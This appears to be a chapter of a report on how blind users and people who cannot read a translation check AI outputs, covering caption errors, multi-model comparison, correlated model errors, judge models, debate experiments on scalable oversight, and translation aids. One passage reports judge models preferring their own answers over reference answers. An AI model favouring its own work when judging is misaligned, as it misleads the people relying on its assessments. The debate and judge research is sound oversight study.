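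### How many errors people notice

The most direct figure comes from an experiment by Hong and Kacorri (2024). Garg and colleagues report that blind participants used a prototype to identify common foods they were holding, such as fizzy drinks, bags of crisps and cans. They noticed only about half of its errors, even after several attempts, possibly because many of the items had a similar shape and size. If people noticed the same share of GPT-4.1's failures on poor photos, they would accept a wrong or incomplete answer for about one poor photo in eight.

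A 2017 study shows how blind people can miss errors that are obvious to anyone who can see the picture. For *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind people read 14 tweets with automatic captions. The researchers warned them that some captions would be wrong, and four were completely wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who said "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick.

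One participant accepted the caption and suggested that the skateboarder might be an older man, which would fit the message. She had told the researchers that she only half trusted captions and normally asked her daughter before sharing a photo. Yet she said she would probably have shared this one.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested whether wording could make people more sceptical. They gave 100 blind and visually impaired Twitter users ten captioned tweets. Some people saw captions that stressed the chance of being right, such as "There's an 80% chance that's a cat". Others saw the same estimate expressed as the chance of being wrong, as in "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". The table gives average ratings for captions that fitted the tweet and captions that did not.

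| | Wording stresses being right | Wording stresses being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in captions that did not fit (out of 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Help from captions that did not fit (out of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Help from captions that fitted (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The differences were small but statistically significant. Using percentages in the captions instead of phrases such as "I'm really confident" made no significant difference. The wording also didn't change how far people trusted the captioning system overall, so it seems to have made them more careful about odd captions without reducing their trust in the rest.

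A caption can fit its context and still be wrong. One tweet asked for wildlife photos, and its caption described a bear swimming. The researchers counted this as a good fit, but the photo showed two otters. Wording that makes people rely more on captions that fit would not protect them from errors like the bear or "100 mg". The software's confidence estimates were also unreliable. It identified an alligator on a golf course as a horse with 98 percent confidence.

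Later work suggests that experienced users have become more suspicious. Most of the users Alharbi and colleagues interviewed would advise beginners to experiment with the apps first, and several warned against relying on them or testing them on anything important. But interviewees can describe only the errors they caught, and the woman with the skateboarder would probably have sounded careful in an interview too.

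The diary study did better by comparing people's trust with the actual photos. Participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, but more than a fifth of its responses to their questions contained something false. They typically gave low ratings after acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. This fits the idea that people keep trusting false answers unless they discover the error, although the study did not count how many errors each person noticed.

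The errors have also become harder to notice. A description that puts a skateboarder in a political tweet's image is strange enough to raise doubts. Today's apps describe most scenes correctly and make smaller mistakes, such as getting a digit wrong on a label, which give a sceptical user much less reason to suspect an error.

### Plain statements of doubt

Several participants in the diary study wanted the app to indicate when a description was uncertain. One suggested the wording "I can't be too sure, but based on what I see, this is probably..." In the earlier interviews, one person wanted a certainty percentage for a scanned document, to know when to find a human reader. Another preferred a phrase such as "less certain", attached to the exact text in doubt.

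Others were unconvinced. One interviewee said the app either worked or did not, and that extra information would only get in the way. Another pointed out that an app cannot calculate its accuracy without the original document to compare against. That is true of any single photo, but developers can measure how often a model is correct across thousands of labelled photos. The resulting percentage will be too high for a user whose photos are worse than those in the test.

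Marking doubtful words did little to help people reading captions, who would have had to interrupt a speaker to act on the marks. Doubt about a bottle is easier to act on because the man can take his time. Garg and colleagues recommend that apps leave out only the parts of a description where the model's confidence is low. The man might then hear the name of the medicine, followed by "I can't read the strength. Turn the bottle to the left." This would be more useful than "80 percent confident", which doesn't show whether the doubt is about the dose or the pharmacy's address.

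An app that declines when it is unsure is hard to build, because simply instructing a model to do so does not work reliably. Garg and colleagues cite a test on similarly poor photos in which accuracy was 78 percent with the best such instructions. An app that declines too often may also lead people to ask a stranger about something they wanted to keep private. One diary participant wanted "at least best-effort estimates with caveats" instead of silence.

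### Telling the app that it is wrong

The teacher who reached the counsellor told Be My AI that the extension number was wrong, and it apologised. The teacher enjoyed this and believed it helped improve the system. It may have, but the apology is not evidence that the company has changed anything, and the next person to photograph a similar phone may get the same kind of error.

Blind people can question a sighted helper's description as it develops, without letting the helper take over. If the helper calls a shirt blue, for example, they can ask whether it is dark or light. At the time of the interviews, Seeing AI gave descriptions, but users could not ask it questions. Chat has since made questioning easier, but no person in the chat can take a fresh look at the object.

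Interviewees differed in how much feedback they wanted to give. One proposed a small pop-up that users could skip. Another, who scanned things very often, said a request after every scan "would drive me crazy". A third considered feedback work and wanted companies to pay for it. Alharbi and colleagues suggest paid audits in which blind people collect errors and the company reports what it has changed. This would be much better for users than a thumbs-down button, because the report would show them whether anyone had read their complaints.

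### Who should do the checking

Checking a description takes effort that sighted people rarely have to make. A sighted person can read the strength of a tablet at a glance, while a blind person may take three photos, try two apps and phone a relative. One person in the survey was frustrated at having to "go through so many hoops" to find out what was in a box or can. Garg and colleagues argue that developers should make models work with the photos blind people actually take before asking for better ones. Their results support this, because sighted people could still recognise the products in photos whose faults made the models fail.

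But many blind people value being able to check for themselves. Alharbi and colleagues describe touch, memory and practice at hearing errors as expertise that designers should support. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study still preferred more information after learning how wrong the captions could be: "I can make that decision whether I want to trust it or not." An app that refused to read any medicine label would spare its users the work of checking, but they would have to go back to asking other people about their prescriptions.

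The two views conflict less than they seem to. To be independent, people need to be able to check an answer when they want to, but that doesn't justify making them check a quarter of their poor photos because the model handles blur badly. Better models would reduce this work, though not eliminate it, and people could still choose when to check. As errors become rarer, people will probably check less often.

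For medicines, the pharmacy can do most of the checking. Some people in the survey had turned to ScripTalk, a system of talking prescription labels that uses radio tags instead of photos. The tag could still be wrong if the pharmacy entered the wrong information, but blur, glare and a curved label would no longer matter. A pharmacist who can read the label would check it once, when filling the bottle, so the man would not have to check it with a camera every morning.

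## Using other AI models as the check

The man with the two medicine bottles could ask a second app to read his label, but he would have to compare the answers himself. Software can compare them for him by sending one photo to several models and reporting where their answers differ. It can also ask one model to judge another's description, or have two models debate it. Unlike the man, these models can examine the photo, but they may misread it in the same way as the model they are checking.

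### Nine descriptions of one photo

Chen and colleagues built a tool that sends a photo and a question to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine answers into single claims, such as "the chair is red", and groups claims about the same thing.

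The user gets a merged description and a short summary. The description joins conflicting claims with "or" and counts the support for each. For a photo of a room, it might include "a small side table or a nightstand" and show that five answers from GPT and Gemini support the table, while one from Claude supports the nightstand. The summary lists what the models agreed on, where they disagreed and details that only one model included. If GPT-4o read the man's label as 100 mg and Gemini read it as 200 mg, the summary would list the strength as a disagreement, and he would know to ask someone.

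Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive light, tried the tool on nine photos, charts and maps. For each image, they had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable in the text, which meant anything probably false, impossible to tell from the image or a matter of opinion. Everyone worked with a single description for three images, a plain list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description and summary for the other three. The last three rows of the table leave out opinions and irrelevant remarks.

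| | One description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |

People flagged almost five times as many claims with the merged text as with one description, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 78 to 88 percent. That rise could easily be chance, since people flagged so few claims in the single descriptions. It is still encouraging that the share didn't fall, because people who flag more usually raise more false alarms.

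Disagreement between the models prompted 112 of the 118 flags in the merged texts. When people had only one description, they mostly objected to missing details. One participant judged a description of a chart to be very reliable because it avoided words like "perhaps", although descriptions of that chart were among those with the most factual errors.

Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best. Most found the plain list tiring because a screen reader reads the descriptions one after another and the listener has to remember them all. When participants could upload their own images, 14 of the 18 they chose concerned high-stakes matters, such as the dose of a medicine or the path of a tornado.

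### What the experiment leaves open

The study counted the errors people found but not the ones they missed, so nobody can calculate recall. Nine descriptions can contain many more false claims than one. People made 0.4 correct flags per image with one description and about 2 with the merged text. If a single description had 2 false claims on average and the merged text had 10, people would have caught 20 percent of the errors in both cases. Counting all the false claims in each text would show how much of the improvement came from having more errors to find.

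It is also unclear whether people lost trust in the right claims, because they gave each text one overall rating. The researchers had deliberately chosen images that were hard to describe, so lower trust was probably appropriate. It might not be appropriate for images that are easy to describe, but the study included none for comparison.

Participants did suspect some true claims. One flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map of American ancestry because only some of the models had mentioned it. Each description covered only a few of the map's dozens of numbers. A claim that appears in only one description may be invented, or the other models may have left it out.

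Answers can also disagree because the questions were worded differently. When asked whether the clothes in an outfit matched, Gemini answered that they didn't really, but it called the outfit fairly standard when asked whether they went well together. The tool normally avoids this by sending every model the same question.

The model that merges the descriptions can make errors too. If it dropped the only reading of "200 mg", the summary would show "100 mg" as agreed, and the man would be worse off than with the plain list.

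A disagreement between models is most useful when the user can settle it. One participant pointed out that if one model called a bottle square and another called it round, he could feel which was right, and would then be "biased against" the other one. A model that gets the shape wrong has clearly misread the photo, though one that gets it right may still have misread the label.

### Why agreement can mislead

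Suppose three models each get 10 percent of their claims wrong, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the others no more likely. All three will then be wrong together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of cases. Even then they may give different wrong answers, which the summary would list as a disagreement. So a claim on which all three agreed would almost certainly be true.

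Suppose that 5 percent of photos mislead all three models in the same way, perhaps because glare hides part of a digit. The models then agree on a false claim in at least 5 percent of cases, 50 times as often as before, although each model is still wrong only 10 percent of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 photos with one claim about each. In the right-hand column, each model makes its other 50 errors independently.

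| | All errors independent | 50 photos mislead all three |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each model | 100 | 100 |
| All three models right | 729 | 808 |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 1 at most | about 50 |
| Share of unanimous answers that are false | 0.1% at most | about 6% |

In the right-hand column, a unanimous answer is false 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single model's answer, so agreement is still some evidence that an answer is true. But comparing the models' answers misses half of each model's errors, and a user who thinks unanimous answers are practically certain will rely on them too much.

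Adding more models of the same kind doesn't solve this. With ten models, the 50 shared errors would remain, but all ten would be right on only about 553 photos, because each extra model makes some independent errors. About 8 percent of the unanimous answers would then be wrong.

Running the same model several times is an even weaker check. It reveals answers that vary at random, but a model that consistently misreads a label will repeat its mistake. If three models each run three times and all nine answers agree, the result can look like nine independent checks, although only three models were used.

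Garg and colleagues found a case in their product photos where all four models made the same mistake. A can of Manwich, a sauce for sloppy joe sandwiches, showed only the "M" of its name and part of a picture of the prepared food. The models relied on the tomatoes, which were easier to see, and identified it as plain tomato sauce. The three models that mistook a box of Sprite Zero for Pepsi probably also filled in missing information with a likely guess, and models that have learned from similar pictures tend to make similar guesses.

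### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, versus the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. People would probably also match more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

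More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Those questions were text only. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 17 freely available models on questions about photos. The models came from eight families, whose members share a design and training methods. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models from different families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to only about three independent voters.

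In the largest of Bugaud's tests, with 20,001 questions, all 17 models were wrong on only 1.1 percent of the questions and all were right on 41.6 percent. On the other 57.3 percent, some models were right and others wrong, so a tool that reported every disagreement would raise doubts about more than half the answers.

A majority vote would avoid these excessive warnings, but it hardly improved accuracy. A vote that gave better models more weight scored 86.7 percent, against 86.3 percent for the best model alone. On 2.5 percent of questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it.

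*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent on legal questions, worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. This is a good argument for showing users the disagreement, as Chen and colleagues did, because a vote hides the minority answer even when it is right.

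How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports results for four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2 and 47 percent of the time, depending on the pair. An app developer could measure this overlap on photos taken by blind people and choose models that rarely fail together.

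Models from different companies can still make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from the same three companies as the models Chen and colleagues used. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The figure may not apply to photos, because a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

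### Answers that ignore the image

One reason vision models fail together is that they sometimes answer without using the relevant part of the image. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of the image each question was about and measured how much the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed. Across six models and three sets of test questions, the probabilities barely changed for 40 to 97 percent of the questions. If a model still answers "100 mg" after someone blurs the number on a label, its answer is not good evidence of what that number is.

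The different models tended to ignore the same images. Their image-processing components did register the blur, because a simple classifier using only their output could tell blurred images from clear ones 72 to 79 percent of the time. But the models changed their answers in only 2 to 11 percent of the same cases.

A model that ignores the image can still answer correctly, because a guess based on what is typical is often right. Zhang also gives six examples in which three models were all wrong with more than 99 percent confidence. Displaying confidence would not have warned anyone about these answers, and comparing the models would not have helped if their wrong answers matched.

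An app could blur the label and ask again, to see whether the first answer depended on the label. This would be worth trying for medicines, but Zhang's results suggest it would not work everywhere. The measure was good at separating a capable model's right answers from its wrong ones on science and maths questions with images, but it typically did little better than chance on tests of basic perception.

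### Models as judges

An app could give another model the photo and one description and ask what is wrong with the description, instead of comparing several descriptions. That model can look for omissions and unsafe advice as well as false claims. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as judges of answers to questions blind people would likely ask about short videos of walking outdoors, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. They sorted the possible failures into 12 types.

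| Area | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or property; wrong position; misread text or missed detail; important information left out |
| Reasoning | Missing or misplaced step; unsupported conclusion; self-contradiction |
| Action | Unsafe advice; advice too vague to follow; failure to ask for a clearer view |
| Communication | Too much irrelevant text; answer cut short |

The researchers started with correct answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert one failure into each. A judge model then saw the video frames, the question and the altered answer, and could name up to two of 12 failure types. GPT-5.4 included the right type 52.6 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9 percent. The five open models scored between 14.9 and 24.6 percent. Guessing two types at random would be right about 17 percent of the time.

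A judge might notice that something is wrong without correctly identifying the type of error, so these scores probably understate how many errors it would catch. In another test, closer to what a user needs, the judge saw a correct answer beside an altered one twice, with the order reversed the second time. Even the best judge, GPT-5.4, chose the correct answer both times in only 65.4 percent of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.2 percent, and random guessing would do so in 25 percent.

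Omissions, self-contradictions and failures to ask for a clearer view were among the hardest failures for both models to identify. To find an omission, a judge has to notice what the answer leaves out and decide whether it matters. For example, leaving out a warning sticker on a medicine bottle matters more than leaving out the colour of the cap.

Judges also favoured their own work. GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2 percent of pairs, regardless of which answer came first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 73.3 percent. Some of their answers may have been better than the reference, so these choices were not necessarily all biased. But the results are a good reason not to let the model that described the photo also approve the description.

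Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove shared errors. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that measured its app's accuracy this way could publish a figure that was too high, and people would need to check a sample of the photos to correct it.

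Better tools can help a judge. Zhao and colleagues gave their judges software for detecting objects and estimating distances, and had them check each kind of failure separately. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, but each check took 64 to 124 seconds instead of about 13.5. Someone checking a medicine bottle might be able to wait that long, but someone about to cross a road could not.

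The researchers also asked two blind or low-vision people to compare answers that a model had revised using feedback from the judges. They preferred the answers revised with the improved judge's feedback in 67.5 percent of comparisons and those revised with the ordinary judge's feedback in 17.5 percent. They rated how clear, useful and safe the answers seemed but could not see the videos, so their preferences are weak evidence about accuracy.

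### Marking the false words

A judge is more useful if it identifies the exact words that are wrong. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 27 teams built systems to do this for answers about images in English, French, Italian and Chinese. The organisers scored the systems by how closely the passages they marked overlapped with those marked by human annotators, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect overlap. The best systems averaged 0.51 across the four languages.

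The systems were also too lenient. They found no errors in 31 to 46 percent of the answers, depending on the language, while annotators found none in only 15.5 to 25.5 percent. So a blind user would have received some answers that contained errors but had no marks.

*Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) describes an entry in which several models voted on each character of the answer. The entry ranked first in three of the four languages. When the models disagreed with one another, the human annotators tended to disagree too. Disagreement between models may therefore mean that the image is ambiguous, in which case a single sighted volunteer might not settle the question either.

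### Four checks from one model

Blind people who edit photos also need to know whether the software did what they asked. *EditScribe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a photo editor that takes instructions such as "remove the orange cat" and then gives four kinds of feedback. GPT-4V generates all four, each from different information.

| Feedback | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Summary of changes | The photos before and after the edit |
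| Judgment of whether the edit worked | Both photos, the instruction and the old and new descriptions |
| New general description | Only the edited photo |
| New description of each object | The edited photo with its objects outlined and numbered |

These differences are useful because a model that sees the user's request while judging an edit may confirm too readily that the edit worked. The model writes the new general description without seeing the request to remove a cat, so it should be less likely to leave the cat out.

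Ten blind or low-vision people tried the editor, and some of them investigated contradictions in the feedback. In one participant's case, a woman was gone from the photo according to the summary of changes, but the judgment was only that nobody could clearly identify her any more. The participant asked whether the background contained a blurred human figure, was told that it did, and concluded that the summary was wrong.

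Other contradictions were false alarms or left people unsure. After one participant brightened a white dog, the description called it cream. Another changed a cat's bow tie from red to blue, and the new description mentioned polka dots. He could not tell whether the edit had added them or the earlier description had left them out.

When the four kinds of feedback matched, people were generally confident. The participant who had investigated the blurred figure felt sure that the editor had removed a bowl from another photo because she had "multiple avenues of confirmation". But all four kinds of feedback came from one model, so if it failed to detect a faint edge of the bowl left in the photo, all four could omit it.

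One participant tested the model with questions whose answers he already knew. After removing the bowl, he asked whether the photo contained a bowl, a dog and a man. He knew there was a dog and no man, so when the model got both right, he was more willing to believe that the bowl was gone. This is a sensible check, and the man with the medicines could use it by photographing a bottle whose strength he knows. But it works best if the known question is as hard as the real one, because a model that recognises a dog may still misread small print.

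Most participants in the study wanted a sighted person to look at an edited photo before they posted it. Some would skip this in an emergency. For a poster about a missing cat, one participant thought a recognisable cat and a phone number would be enough.

### Debate over a hidden text

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can choose the right answer even if they could not have worked it out alone.

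Khan and colleagues tested debate between AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly, so the judge knew which ones were real.

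Human judges, who never saw the whole story, chose the right answer 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent of the time with debates. Models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, which suggests that it was easier to argue well for the right answer than for the wrong one.

Later experiments supported part of this result. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker models as judges and compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate was better than consultancy in all the tasks. It was also better than answering alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information and was just less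 capable.

In 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues found that debate led humans to correct their judgments but did not have this effect on weaker AI models. If a company has a small model judge the debate instead of the user who cannot check the output, it might therefore lose this benefit.

These results favour debate for people who lack access but can follow an argument, such as the man with the bottles. But the story experiments had two advantages that he would not have. One was that a debater always argued for the right answer. If two models both misread his label as "100 mg", they would have nothing to debate. An app could make one of them argue for "200 mg", but only if it had already identified that as the likely alternative.

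The judges also had quotations they could trust. Software can check a quotation against a digital text with certainty, but to check one against a photo it has to read the photo, which is the step in doubt. If one model keeps reading the label as "100 mg" and the other as "200 mg", the man learns only that they disagree, which he could have learned faster from the summary in Chen and colleagues' tool.

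A debate about the bottle could still help if it produced claims he could check. If one model argues that the label shows last week's date and a full supply of 60 tablets, he can shake the bottle, feel that it is nearly empty and reject that argument. Without such a clue, the models could agree on which small part of the photo would settle the dispute and send only that part to a sighted volunteer. The volunteer would need a few seconds to read the number and would not see the man's name. The crop would have to include the whole number, and the volunteer could not notice a warning sticker elsewhere on the bottle.

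## Deciding whether to share a translation one cannot read

A doctor who has her discharge instructions translated into Spanish knows what the sheet should say but can't read the Spanish. She has to choose between giving the sheet to the patient and holding it back until someone bilingual can read it.

Holding back every sheet would be safest, but patients also go home at night and at weekends, when a bilingual reviewer may be hard to find. Several aids can help a sender decide which translations need a reviewer. In the main experiment on these aids, the best ones raised the share of correct decisions by about ten percentage points, but people still judged roughly a third of the bad translations safe to share.

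### Four aids and one wrong dose

In an invented example, the doctor writes, "Inject 1.2 mg of liraglutide under the skin once daily." The translation reads, "Inyecte 1,2 mg de liraglutida debajo de la piel tres veces al día." The drug, the amount and the place are right, but "tres veces al día" means three times a day.

The first aid highlights suspected errors. It relies on *quality estimation*, in which a model predicts how good a translation is without a correct one to compare it with. Some of these models give only a score, while others, such as xCOMET-XXL, mark suspicious words as minor, major or critical errors. If the model catches the error, the doctor sees "tres veces al día" highlighted as critical. She then has good reason to hold the sheet back, but she still doesn't know what the highlighted words mean. If the model finds nothing, she may see a message such as "AI did not detect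 any errors", which is worse than seeing no message.

For a written verdict, a language model reads both texts and describes the quality of the translation in a sentence or two of English. If "once daily" has become "three times daily", the verdict should point out the error, but it could instead describe the translation as clear and accurate. The doctor cannot tell whether the verdict is right, and the model may make the same mistake as the translation software.

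With *backtranslation*, software turns the Spanish back into English without seeing the original. The doctor reads "Inject 1.2 mg of liraglutide under the skin three times daily" beside her own sentence and finds the error herself. *M-GATE* (2026) traces researchers' use of this check back to 1970. It is easy with one sentence, but on a two-page sheet she would have to compare every line, and most differences would be harmless, such as "beneath the skin" for "under the skin".

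The fourth aid, described in *ASKQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), does some of that comparing for her. A language model splits the English sentence into single facts, and another model discards any that contradict the sentence. The first model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation. For the doctor's sentence, the result might look like this.

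| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| How much liraglutide should the patient inject? | 1.2 mg | 1.2 mg |
| Where should the patient inject it? | Under the skin | Under the skin |
| How often should the patient inject it? | Once daily | Three times daily |

The answers in the last row differ, so the table shows them in another colour. A question table can't be more reliable than the backtranslation it relies on, and it misses any detail the questions don't cover. If nobody asks where to inject the drug, the table won't show that the translation has dropped "under the skin".

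Backtranslations and question tables are proxy checks because they give the doctor English text that she can judge for herself. With highlights and verdicts, she can only believe or disbelieve another model's assessment.

### What people decided with each aid

Ki and colleagues compared the four aids in *Should I Share this Translation?*. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed both attention checks. For each of 20 Spanish translations of sentences about COVID-19, participants decided whether it was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed bilingual review first, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same translation with one of the four aids and decided again. Eighteen people used each aid.

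Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten in need of review. Five of the safe ones contained a harmless flaw, such as a misspelling. Those in need of review contained errors that the researchers had inserted with GPT-4o. Most of these errors changed the meaning, and two were omissions.

| | Highlights | Written verdict | Backtranslation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
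| Correct decisions before the aid | 59.3% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Correct decisions with the aid | 64.7% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
| Good translations accepted, with the aid | 75.3% | 70.9% | 80.5% | 84.8% |
| Bad translations held back, with the aid | 54.6% | 68.1% | 62.2% | 68.7% |

Question tables led to the most correct decisions, but the people who got them had also started ahead. Backtranslation produced a slightly larger gain (11.3 points versus 10.6), and the final difference between the two was not statistically significant. Someone choosing between them could reasonably pick backtranslation because it is free and takes one click. The gain from highlights was small enough to be due to chance. One participant complained that the tool "doesn't tell me what the highlighted translated words mean".

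People were much better at confirming good translations than at catching bad ones. Before seeing any aid, they accepted 73.3 percent of the good translations and held back 50.9 percent of the bad ones, so they did about as well as chance on the bad ones. They still accepted good translations more often than bad ones, so they weren't guessing blindly. Spanish and English use the same numerals and have many similar words, which may have helped a little.

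The aids improved both figures in most groups, but people using question tables would still have shared 31 percent of the bad translations, and people using backtranslation would have shared 38 percent. Sharing a bad translation is the more dangerous mistake because it can change what a patient injects, while holding back a good one takes a reviewer a few minutes.

Written verdicts look better if the main aim is to catch errors. They did almost as well as question tables on the bad translations. By the published counts, people who saw verdicts went from holding back about 53 percent of bad translations to about 68 percent. But verdicts brought no improvement on the good translations, because they led some people to reject ones they would have accepted.

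Participants' own ratings would not have revealed any of this. They rated verdicts, backtranslations and question tables equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5. One participant explained why they liked the verdicts: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." But someone who can't read the translation can't tell when a verdict is wrong.

### Confidence-weighted accuracy and over-reliance

A person who shares a bad translation with full confidence won't look for a second opinion, while one who has doubts might. Ki and colleagues therefore also report *confidence-weighted accuracy*. Each decision earns the person's confidence divided by 5, with a plus sign if the decision was right and a minus sign if it was wrong:

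confidence-weighted accuracy = average of ± (confidence / 5)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the doctor makes two right decisions, with confidence 5 and 3, and two wrong ones, with confidence 1 and 5, her score is (1 + 0.6 − 0.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.1.

The measure penalizes confident mistakes, but it rewards honest doubt less than it seems to. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.2 by always claiming full confidence and 0.04 by always rating their confidence 1. Anyone who does better than chance can raise their score by claiming more confidence. In this experiment, the scores rose about as much as the gains in accuracy alone would predict, so the improvement seems to be real.

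The next table gives these scores and the researchers' measure of over-reliance, the share of decisions that people changed from right to wrong after seeing the aid. The last two rows split those changes by type. Each group made 360 decisions.

| | Highlights | Written verdict | Backtranslation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted accuracy before | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.188 | 0.282 |
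| Confidence-weighted accuracy with the aid | 0.239 | 0.353 | 0.388 | 0.488 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 10.0% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Good translations newly rejected | 20 | 31 | 10 | 16 |
| Bad translations newly accepted | 16 | 17 | 16 | 12 |

This measure counts over-reliance on the aid, not on the translation. By this measure, verdicts caused nearly twice as much over-reliance as backtranslation, but in 31 of the 48 cases where a verdict led someone to the wrong decision, the person had rightly accepted a good translation and then rejected it. If we count only the harmful direction, where people newly accepted bad translations, the four aids are close together, with 12 to 17 cases in each group.

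Most of the bad translations people would have shared were ones they had accepted from the start and never reconsidered. With backtranslation, for example, people kept 52 bad translations they had already accepted and newly accepted 16. In at least some of those cases, they missed a clue in the English text. One participant who used question tables mentioned "small but seriously important words I missed". Short tables probably help because they make such words easier to notice.

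### When most translations are good

Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, far more than a doctor would normally see with Spanish. Martos and colleagues found that 7 percent of the sections of discharge instructions that AI translated into Spanish contained errors that could affect a patient's care. Suppose a doctor checks 100 such sections and does as well as the people in the experiment.

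| | No aid | Question table |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sections held back (of 7) | about 4 | about 5 |
| Bad sections shared | about 3 | about 2 |
| Good sections held back (of 93) | about 25 | about 14 |

The table prevents about one harmful section in 100 from reaching a patient, and it saves the reviewer from reading 11 good sections unnecessarily. Only about a quarter of the sections the doctor holds back would need correcting. The saving is useful, but the doctor may also get into the habit of clicking "share" when errors are rare, and no experiment has tested whether this happens.

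Newer models make even fewer errors. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports that Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of a sample of 100 instructions to be accurate. By contrast, Martos and colleagues found harmful errors in 92 percent of sections in Somali. Nearly every Somali section therefore needs a reviewer, so a doctor with a Somali-speaking patient doesn't need an aid to decide whether to share the translation unreviewed.

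### Doctors judging Chinese instructions

An earlier experiment by Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, used real doctors and real machine errors. The researchers took 28 sentences from emergency discharge instructions at a San Francisco hospital, choosing many that were likely to be mistranslated, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual doctors then judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could do.

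Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. Thirty-five saw a backtranslation, also from Google Translate. The other 30 saw a quality label. A model called COMET-QE scored each translation between −1 and 1, and the researchers converted the score into one of three labels: the meaning was "consistent with the source", the translation kept "most of the meaning", or it kept "only some".

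Confidence-weighted accuracy, this time in hundredths, rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels. With backtranslation it rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be chance. But backtranslation was much better than quality labels at exposing errors that could hurt someone. The table shows, for some of the inadequate translations, the share of doctors who rightly refused to hand them over.

| Content of the sentence | Possible harm | Backtranslation | Quality label |
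|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

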